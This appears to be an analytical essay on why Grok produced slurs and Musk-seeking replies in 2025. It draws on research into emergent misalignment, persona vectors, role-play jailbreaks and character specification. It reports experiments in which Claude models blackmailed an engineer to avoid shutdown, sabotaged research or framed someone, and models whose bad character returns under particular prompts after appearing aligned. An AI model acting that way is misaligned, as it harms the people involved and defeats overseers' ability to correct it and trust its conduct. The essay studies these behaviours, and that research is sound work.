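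$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{character}} P(\text{reply} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character} \mid \text{context})$$

The context is everything the model has received, including the system prompt and the thread. The first factor is the chance that a given character would write this reply at this point. The second is the weight the model gives that character, and it follows Bayes' rule:

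$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{context}) \propto P(\text{context} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

So a character becomes more probable when the context is the kind of text likely to appear around that character. P(character) is the character's probability before the model reads the context, and it depends on training.

Suppose only three characters could be writing Grok's replies: a careful assistant, a blunt pundit and a bigoted troll. The numbers here are invented. Training has given the characters probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent. When a user asks who somebody is, the assistant never answers with an ethnic slur, the pundit does so 1 percent of the time and the troll 50 percent. The overall chance of a slur is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6 percent.

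Now the developer adds a line saying the speaker doesn't mind offending people. Suppose such a line would appear in 2 percent of descriptions of the assistant, 20 percent of those of the pundit and 40 percent of those of the troll. Multiplying the old weights by these figures gives 0.018, 0.018 and 0.004. Dividing each by their sum, 0.04, gives new weights of 45, 45 and 10 percent. The chance of a slur is now about nine times higher, although the line mentions no ethnic group.

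A thread full of abuse is also evidence about which character is writing. Suppose the pundit is twice as likely as the assistant to appear in such a thread, and the troll eight times as likely.

| Context | Assistant | Pundit | Troll | Chance of a slur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.6% |
| The line about offending | 45% | 45% | 10% | 5.5% |
| The abusive thread | 78% | 16% | 7% | 3.6% |
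| Both | 21% | 42% | 37% | 19% |

The line and the thread together have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. But the result also depends heavily on the starting weights. If training had given the troll a starting weight of 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the same line and thread would produce a slur only about 1 percent of the time. On this account, a bad prompt and weak post-training are compatible explanations for the July replies, because the damage a prompt can do depends on which characters post-training has left likely enough for a prompt to bring out.

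### Narrow training that changes the whole character

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

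*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, repeated the experiment with bad advice. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They gave every copy 44 unrelated prompts and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

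Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a health dataset in which a quarter of the answers were bad was enough to cause it. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which gave the model no examples to imitate. The researchers therefore think training may easily produce a broadly bad character, perhaps because the model already represents one.

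Marks and colleagues explain these results by asking what sort of character would give a particular answer to a question. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most to be malicious. Training on the insecure code therefore makes the model more likely to take on a malicious character, including when it answers the questions about money and power.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to Grok. If Grok had been trained on the "politically incorrect" statements Musk collected in June, emergent misalignment would be a serious possibility. But xAI blamed the July replies on the prompt. If that is right, the training experiments are relevant only if context can change a model's character in a similar way to training.

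### Directions that track a character

Some evidence for that comes from inside the models. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a particular pattern of change across such a list. Researchers can add or subtract a direction, which they call steering, and see how the model's answers change.

Wang and colleagues used a tool that splits GPT-4o's activations into about 2.1 million components, and looked for those that training on bad advice had strengthened. The component that most affected misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Context alone can also activate it, as happened when a user tried to get round the safety training by telling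 the model to play a character.

Several of the other influential components related to sarcasm. That makes sense if the model has to account for terrible advice, which a writer may give out of malice or as a joke. Reasoning models sometimes named the new character in their written reasoning. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained with reinforcement learning to produce insecure code referred to a "bad boy persona", while the original tended to mention its role as ChatGPT.

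The training also weakened some components. The one it weakened most responds to explanatory writing and is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring this component reduced misalignment to below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested. The post speculates that taking on any new persona involves suppressing the default one.

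Work at Anthropic the same year connects training and context more directly. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation all moved the model along the same directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions within the first 0.22 percent of the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model. These early directions could still steer the finished assistant, so post-training had changed how strongly the model expressed the traits without erasing the directions.

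These results support the claim that an assistant's character is built from what the model learned by predicting human text. They are weaker evidence that the model represents a speaker, because a direction that responds to villains' dialogue could encode nasty language in general. Steering along that direction would produce nasty answers either way.

### The assistant as a default character

Marks and colleagues combine this evidence into a theory they call the persona selection model. A model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the strictest form of the theory, fine-tuning is only evidence that updates the weights in the sum, but Marks and colleagues think this is probably too strong.

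One of their own experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to flip a coin. Heads means that Claude solves a dice puzzle, and tails means that it writes a script for poisoning a city's water. The model then had to continue the user's words, and its own preferences should not have affected how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the same model before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances, so post-training had changed how the model wrote the user's words as well as the Assistant's.

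*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how firmly post-training keeps a model in the Assistant character. The researchers told three open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, to play 275 roles, and recorded the average activations for each role over 240 questions. The roles differed mainly along a direction that ran from figures like ghosts and bards to evaluators and consultants. The default Assistant was close to the professional end. When the researchers took models that had only been pre-trained and steered them toward that end, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants, so the direction seems to come from helpful people in the training text.

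A prompt could easily change how the models behaved. When it told them to play a character likely to cooperate, they gave harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Without the character, they gave harmful answers to the same kind of question 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time.

Lu and colleagues also had other models play users in long conversations, with no system prompt for the model under test. The tested model stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away in therapy-like talks and discussions of AI consciousness. Its position depended mostly on the latest message. A statistical model using only that message's text explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next answer's position. In a separate test, a first answer further from the Assistant made a harmful second answer more likely. Harm was common when the model played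 a demon but not when it played an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

The researchers then tried to hold the models in place by changing the activations during a conversation:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the direction toward the Assistant, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and τ is the lowest permitted value. If ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ falls below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise it changes nothing. This cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 percent without making the models less capable on four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. But they tested mid-sized models without reasoning, and a current Grok might be harder to move away from the Assistant.

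These findings suggest opposite effects on the X reply bot. Short practical requests kept Lu's models close to the Assistant, and the first question in the Steinberg thread was a request of this kind. But requests for a particular writer's voice moved the models away from the Assistant, and the restored instruction to answer like a human was similar to those requests.

### Priming through context alone

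Betley's team had tested whether emergent misalignment could happen without training by putting up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's prompt, and saw no broad misalignment. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, tried again with newer models and a different kind of example. The prompt showed an assistant answering "Think about a number" five times, then asked it to pick 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. The conditions differed only in the numbers, which were neo-Nazi and anti-police codes such as 88 and 1312 in one condition and lucky, emergency or arbitrary numbers in others. A baseline had no examples. Abram ran each condition 100 times on three Claude models and counted the dark or authoritarian figures among the guests.

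| Model | Effect of the numbers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Clear shift toward dark figures; after extremist codes, a few guest lists made up entirely of Nazi leaders |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (most capable) | Same direction, two to four times weaker; no all-Nazi lists |

An inferred character would explain the Nazi guest lists well. Somebody who thinks of 14, 18, 88 and 1488 when asked for a number is probably a neo-Nazi, and would invite different people to dinner than a helpful assistant would. It's a weaker explanation for why Sonnet also moved toward darker guests after lucky numbers, which don't suggest a sinister speaker. And since 88 stands for "Heil Hitler", the model could simply associate the number with Nazis, without representing anybody who holds those views.

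The experiment still shows that a few short lines can change a model's answer on an unrelated subject without any training. But context that sometimes changed Sonnet's answer completely had no effect on Haiku's, so results from one company's models aren't enough to predict how Grok would have responded to the July prompt.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the mathematics behind the sum. They showed Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each with the answer a certain character would give. Three of the five characters were a psychopath, a narcissist and a Machiavellian schemer. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. Their equation for the odds of the new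 character *c* against its absence *c′*, given the context *x*, is:

$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant *b* reflects the starting weights, *m* is the strength of any steering and *N* is the number of examples. The researchers fitted *a*, *b*, γ and α to the model's behaviour. The equation predicts that early examples will have little visible effect, and that the model will then change quickly before levelling off in the new character. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data they had held back.

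That is a very good fit, and it suggests why a prompt can seem harmless until one more line or post changes how the model behaves. But the equation also fitted a task that involved no character, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news. The results therefore show that evidence in the context adds up in a regular way, but not that it adds up to a belief about a speaker.

### Whether copying explains as much

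A simpler explanation of the July replies doesn't assume that the model inferred a character. A model that only follows instructions and continues patterns would also turn abusive if its prompt told it to match the tone of an abusive thread.

Some of the research on personas has this problem too. In *Toxicity in CHATGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues assigned ChatGPT 90 personas through its system prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, its toxicity rose from 0.11 without a persona to 0.62 as "a bad person". But the prompt told ChatGPT to copy the persona's style, and most of the questions asked it to say something bad about a country, religion or other group. A model that just followed these instructions literally would produce the same result. Sonnet also simply copied in some of Abram's tests. When the five answers were nonsense words such as "blarn", it ignored the dinner party and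 wrote nonsense in about 40 percent of its replies.

The persona account can also explain any result if the character is chosen after the result is known. A model that becomes hateful may have inferred a hateful speaker, and one that stays polite under the same prompt may have inferred an assistant who is humouring the user. The account needs to predict something that copying does not, and the best candidate is a change in traits that neither the instructions nor the examples mention.

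Emergent misalignment is such a change. But if the training data contain the same insecure code and the user's request explicitly asks for it, the model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. The difference strengthens the case, because a model that only learned to copy the code should have changed in the same way both times. However, the researchers who developed the technique offer another explanation, which is that the request makes the bad code less surprising, so training changes the model less.

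*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a more specific effect in models trained on stories whose characters behaved in opposite ways. The assistant then behaved like the character that resembled it more, whereas simple copying wouldn't favour either character. This effect, too, came from training, although it also appeared when a system prompt gave the model a persona other than its default.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues compared training and context directly in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026). They first removed test questions that mixed up two traits. They then strengthened 24 traits, one at a time, through a system prompt, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured how all the others changed. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the intended one. Changes caused by a system prompt correlated at 0.58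 with those caused by fine-tuning for the same trait, so experiments on training are a useful but imperfect guide to what a prompt will do.

If models inferred humanlike characters, their traits should also change together as they do in people. The correlation with the human pattern was only 0.32, and some results contradicted that pattern. Training a model to be cooperative made it less caring toward users and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues also found changes that appeared whichever trait they trained, so those changes can't be evidence about a particular character. They think the differences between methods count against a strong form of the persona selection model.

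Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of context alone in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They told 13 models that a user liked or disliked risk, then asked for choices unrelated to risk, such as a phone case in "vivid tangerine" or "muted pewter". All the models changed some of these choices along with the user's attitude to risk, although the literal description gave them no reason to do so.

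Five of the models then had to choose in 477 invented scenarios. When the prompt added that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, the choice still shifted noticeably in 38 to 76 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model. When the prompt stated a definite preference, the choice shifted in only 0 to 4 percent of them. Ren and colleagues found that the models could correctly report having no preference and still choose as if they had one. If Grok works the same way, telling it to disregard Musk's beliefs would be less effective than giving it a position.

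Even this doesn't prove that a model imagines a person. The model may only have learned that risk and bright colours go together in text, without connecting them to a person. But applying such a link goes beyond following instructions, and links of this kind would be enough for a line in a system prompt about offending people to change answers on other subjects.

Grok's most notorious replies came from threads that already contained the abuse, so it is hard to tell whether Grok inferred a character or only followed instructions and copied the thread. A better test would put xAI's three lines in the system prompt and ask ordinary questions with no thread. Grok should become blunter and chattier under either explanation, but if it infers a character, it should also change in ways the lines don't cover, such as how honest it is or what it says about Jews.

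## Whether a thin specification explains the episodes

When Ren and colleagues stated a definite preference in the prompt, irrelevant details had almost no effect on their models' choices. This suggests a single explanation for much of what Grok did in 2025: xAI had left so much about Grok undecided that other people's text determined it. Willison had a version of this idea in July 2025, when he thought Grok 4 "may have a weird sense of identity", because when asked for its opinion, it searched for one that Grok or its owner had already expressed.

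As a general argument, it has four premises:

1. Grok's specification settled little about who it was or what it valued.
2. The questions and threads it received called for an identity or an opinion.
3. The model took one from the nearest source, such as the thread, a search result or its owner.
4. A fuller specification would have prevented this.

### How much xAI had settled

The prompts xAI published in May 2025 gave Grok a name, a maker and a few lines about skepticism, but no opinions. That supports the first premise only if post-training added little, and outsiders know hardly anything about Grok's post-training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, gave xAI 14 points out of 100. The average was 40, and xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score.

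Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* breaks this score down for Grok 3. xAI got no points for disclosing what it tells the people who write training examples, which abilities it aimed for in post-training, or how it trained the model to avoid harm. It also didn't disclose whether it had derived Grok 3 from another model, for example by distillation, so it remains possible that Grok 3 inherited part of its character from another company's chatbot.

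xAI received these zeros because it published too little. It could have given its graders a hundred-page guide to Grok's character without publishing it and still scored zero.

The Grok 4 card is better evidence, because in it xAI explains where it put its safeguards. (Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* goes too far in claiming that xAI shares no information about its data, risks or safeguards, since this card describes some safeguards.) xAI writes that its "primary safeguard" against lying, political bias and similar tendencies was a set of instructions in the system prompt. It also put Grok's basic refusal policy there, and found that the model then refused far more harmful requests. It admits that earlier versions of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". xAI did give Grok 4 some safety training, but a model with a firm character from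 training should have needed these instructions less.

xAI's test for political bias gives an idea of what the company wanted. It asks Grok pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model then judges whether Grok was more forceful, hedged more or used more moral language in one answer than in the other. The scale runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias), and Grok 4 averaged 0.36. A developer could get this score down to 0 without deciding what Grok thinks about either question. So xAI had specified that Grok should treat both sides alike, which is a value of a kind, but doesn't help a model that has to name the side it supports.

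Grok also had one settled belief about itself, that it had no personal opinions. It wrote this in Willison's trace, and could have learned it in post-training or from other chatbots' answers on the web. It could have given Willison that answer, just as it could have answered "none" when Goodside asked for its surname. The first premise is therefore most convincing if it is narrowed to the claim that xAI had not decided what Grok should do when someone asks for its opinion or a fact about it and there is none to report.

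By 2026 xAI was using more written policy in training. According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI fine-tuned the model on examples in which it reasons about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests to improve its judgement of when to refuse. But this policy covers requests for help breaking the law and has little to do with who Grok is. SpaceXAI describes all of Grok 4.5's training in one sentence.

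### The episodes and their rival causes

The second and third premises are about individual episodes, and each episode has other possible causes. A missing identity is worth adding to the explanation only if it explains something the other causes don't.

| Episode in 2025 | Explicit instruction | Copying the thread | Search habit | Training towards Musk | What a missing identity adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
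| South Africa replies, May | Main cause | No | No | No sign | Nothing |
| Replies in Musk's voice, early July | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Perhaps something |
| Slurs and praise of Hitler, 8 July | Strong | Strong | No sign | Unknown | Little |
| Accepting the name MechaHitler, 8 July | Partial | Strong | No sign | No | Something: Grok had no guidance on new names |
| Searches for Musk's views, July | None found | No | Strong | Possible | A lot: why Grok wanted somebody's opinion |
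| "Hitler" as a surname, July | None found | No | Strong | No | A lot: why Grok looked for a name |
| Explanations of its suspension, August | None known | Likely | Likely | No | Little: Grok lacked facts about X |
| Praise of Musk, November | None known | Partial | Unknown | Possible | Unclear |

The searches for Musk and for a surname fit the argument best. A habit of searching explains only why Grok ran a search, while the missing opinion or name explains what it was looking for. Willison's test supports this, since he reported no search for Musk when he reworded the question so that it no longer asked for Grok's own view. In the statement Willison copied, xAI also traced both faults to something Grok lacked.

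Even here, the gap isn't a complete explanation. Grok also had no preference about mangoes, but it didn't consult Musk about them. It consulted him about colonising Mars when nobody had asked for its preference.

"The nearest source" is also too vague. It was Musk in Willison's run and Grok's own past statements in @wasted_alpha's, and an argument that allows either answer predicts very little. A stricter version would rank the sources. The model would use text already in its input if that contains an answer, search if not, and rely on its training if it can't search. This fits the reply bot, which took the name MechaHitler from a thread, and the app, which had no thread and searched. It also predicts that with search switched off and no thread, Grok 4 should either decline to take a side or give whatever opinion its training made likely. In Promptfoo's test, which forced Grok 4 to take a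 position, those opinions were left of centre and didn't sound much like Musk.

A thin specification explains the South Africa replies least well. Somebody at xAI had told the reply bot what to say, and the bot repeated it in threads where nobody had asked what it was or what it thought.

The replies of 8 July are harder to explain by a thin specification, because the restored instructions did specify a character. Lines such as the one calling Grok "maximally based" gave it a fuller character than the reply bot's May prompt did. A defender of the argument can reasonably answer that these lines set Grok's manner without setting its values or limits. But that answer implies that the content of a specification matters more than its length.

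xAI's replays are a bigger problem for the argument. The company says the bad replies disappeared once it deleted the restored block, although nobody had given Grok a fuller identity in the meantime. Whatever was missing from its specification before the update was presumably still missing in the replays, so the gap can't have been sufficient. It may still have made Grok easier to push, which is how a weak default character would show up in the persona research.

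The reply about Epstein in Musk's voice may not have been an isolated case. According to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*, many testers reported that the Grok of early July sometimes answered in the first person as Musk. The restored "just like a human" line can't explain any such replies from before Monday night. Musk had said that Grok would be retrained, and a model trained on a lot of his posts could pick up his voice along with his opinions. Grok could also have copied a post it found in a search. The prompt told the bot that it was Grok, so a missing name didn't cause these replies.

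The argument is even weaker for the November flattery. A gap in Grok's values could make it say whatever a user seemed to want, but wouldn't explain why it called Musk in particular fitter than LeBron James.

### Whether written principles make a model steadier

The best evidence on the fourth premise comes from Anthropic, which has published a long document, Claude's constitution, on how its model should act and why. Lawfare, a site about law and security, calls it "a comprehensive account of who this being is supposed to be". Claude is therefore a useful contrast with Grok, although the two models differ in many other ways.

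In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main problem was that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the test had it acting on its own with tools. They think that when training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what its pre-training text suggests an AI would do, and much of the text about AI is science fiction.

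One check varied the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The trained character seems to have been partly attached to the name. But the model still misbehaved often under the name Claude, so a well-specified identity in chats did not protect it elsewhere.

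This is the third premise in another setting, where the model falls back on pre-training. The researchers then tried to fill the gap by training Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways, and averaged the results over three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas much like the test, with the AI behaving well | 15% |
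| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | about 3% |
| Chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | about 1% |

The result from the advice chats is the most important, because the chats looked nothing like the test. In them, the user faced the dilemma, and the AI had no tools and nothing at stake. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the test. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19 percent.

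Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the constitution doesn't directly mention such scenarios. In a smaller model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Another of their findings is closer to Grok's problem. After this training, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The researchers took this as a sign that the models did not fully identify with the Claude persona, and they saw the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5. So a model can learn a detailed description of its character and still not treat it as a description of itself. Grok 4 also searched Musk's posts when it was asked "What do you think?" xAI's instruction to "represent the identity you already know" depends on the model treating what it has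 learned about Grok as a description of itself.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested written principles on models from other developers. Between pre-training and fine-tuning, they trained each model on invented documents discussing a specification. Their specification for the shutdown dilemmas explained how fear of being replaced can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary one-question chats.

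On dilemmas like Anthropic's, training on both the documents and chats with written reasoning cut misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one of Alibaba's Qwen models and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training on the chats alone left the rates at 48 and 14 percent, and training on the documents alone also left them well above 5 and 7 percent. The advantage may shrink with more training, since the ordinary method caught up on one of the models with enough examples.

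Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and the third added many detailed subrules. With only the rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify doing harm. One Qwen model did this 20 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. xAI's July repairs to Grok were mostly rules without explanations, such as the one against searching. Because Li and colleagues studied training rather than prompts, their result can't show that explaining the ban to Grok would have made it work better, but trying this would take little effort.

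Anthropic's later experience is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude was also among the systems that he says recently attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up disallowed actions, even though Anthropic had given it a detailed constitution.

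Lindsey and Kutasov don't necessarily disagree, since Kutasov's team also found that some training generalises badly. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, its blackmail rate dropped to almost zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained differently. These findings make plausible a modest version of the fourth premise, that teaching a model the reasons behind its principles, in varied settings, can make its conduct steadier. It doesn't follow that any long specification would do so, and none of these experiments tested whether a model takes its political opinions from its owner.

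### Stability under a prompt and under pressure

A developer can also give a model a character by describing it in the prompt, without further training. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave several models descriptions of people with mild, moderate or severe signs of ADHD and had the models fill in a questionnaire in separate conversations. The description accounted for 92.3 percent of the variation in scores, differences between repeated runs for 6.8 percent, and the choice of model for only 0.3 percent. Observer ratings showed a similar pattern.

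So a clear description can produce much the same character in different developers' models, at least for the trait it describes. That would help a company that wanted Grok to behave consistently. But a bad description could shape a model just as reliably, which is a reason to take the restored July instructions seriously as a cause. The study measured stability between separate conversations, where no hostile user was trying to talk the model out of its role. Lu and colleagues did apply pressure, and they describe the default Assistant's position as "somewhat fragile".

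A fuller specification may also come too late to change a model's character. Qureshi's interview notes summarise experiments by Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code study. He tried to correct models with bad characters by mixing in good training data, fine-tuning them again, or supplying an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. The models then seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the original character often came back under particular prompts. There is no direct evidence that xAI had trained a bad character into Grok by July 2025, but if it had, adding a well-written identity might only have hidden it.

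Two of the episodes would probably have been easy to prevent. xAI could have told Grok 4 that it has no surname, and that it may decline to take sides in a war even when a user wants a one-word answer. Preventing the MechaHitler replies would have been harder, because Grok would have had to keep refusing despite an instruction in its own prompt to match the thread. Preventing the South Africa replies would have required a model that would disregard its developer's prompt. Developers have reason to be wary of such a model, since they also use the system prompt to fix mistakes.

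### A character written by its owner

The fourth premise awkwardly implies that training Grok to hold Musk's opinions would also have given it a fuller specification. That training would have stopped the embarrassing searches, but only by hiding whose views users were getting.

Li and colleagues show how easily this can happen. They trained one copy of a small Llama model from Meta on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, by a love of affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a love of America. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences. The results differed in ways that nobody could have predicted from the cheese statements alone. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American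 answers to political questions about the economy and culture.

A company could do this on purpose or without noticing. Musk's plan to train Grok on the work of SpaceX employees could have a similar effect if their messages explain the company's decisions in terms of his beliefs. Outsiders would also find this kind of influence harder to detect than a line in a prompt. Wyatt Walls exposed the February instruction about Musk and Trump with a screenshot, whereas one of Kutasov's training sets had about 12,000 stories. Publishing the principles behind such stories helps, but the stories can still carry assumptions missing from the principles.

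The available figures don't suggest that a detailed identity has to make a model loyal to its maker. In Finke and Casper's study, Anthropic's models favoured their own company much less than xAI's did, although Anthropic had published far more about its model's character. That comparison covers company scandals, not political opinions, and other differences between the two companies could explain the result.

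A developer can also specify a model's character without giving it the owner's opinions. It can say that the model is separate from the company's chief executive, that it has no duty to agree with him, and that it may explain that it doesn't take sides when pressed for a political opinion. These rules still reflect somebody's choices, because people disagree about which questions are political. If a model refused to take sides on whether vaccines work or who won an election, it would be withholding an answer that the evidence supports.
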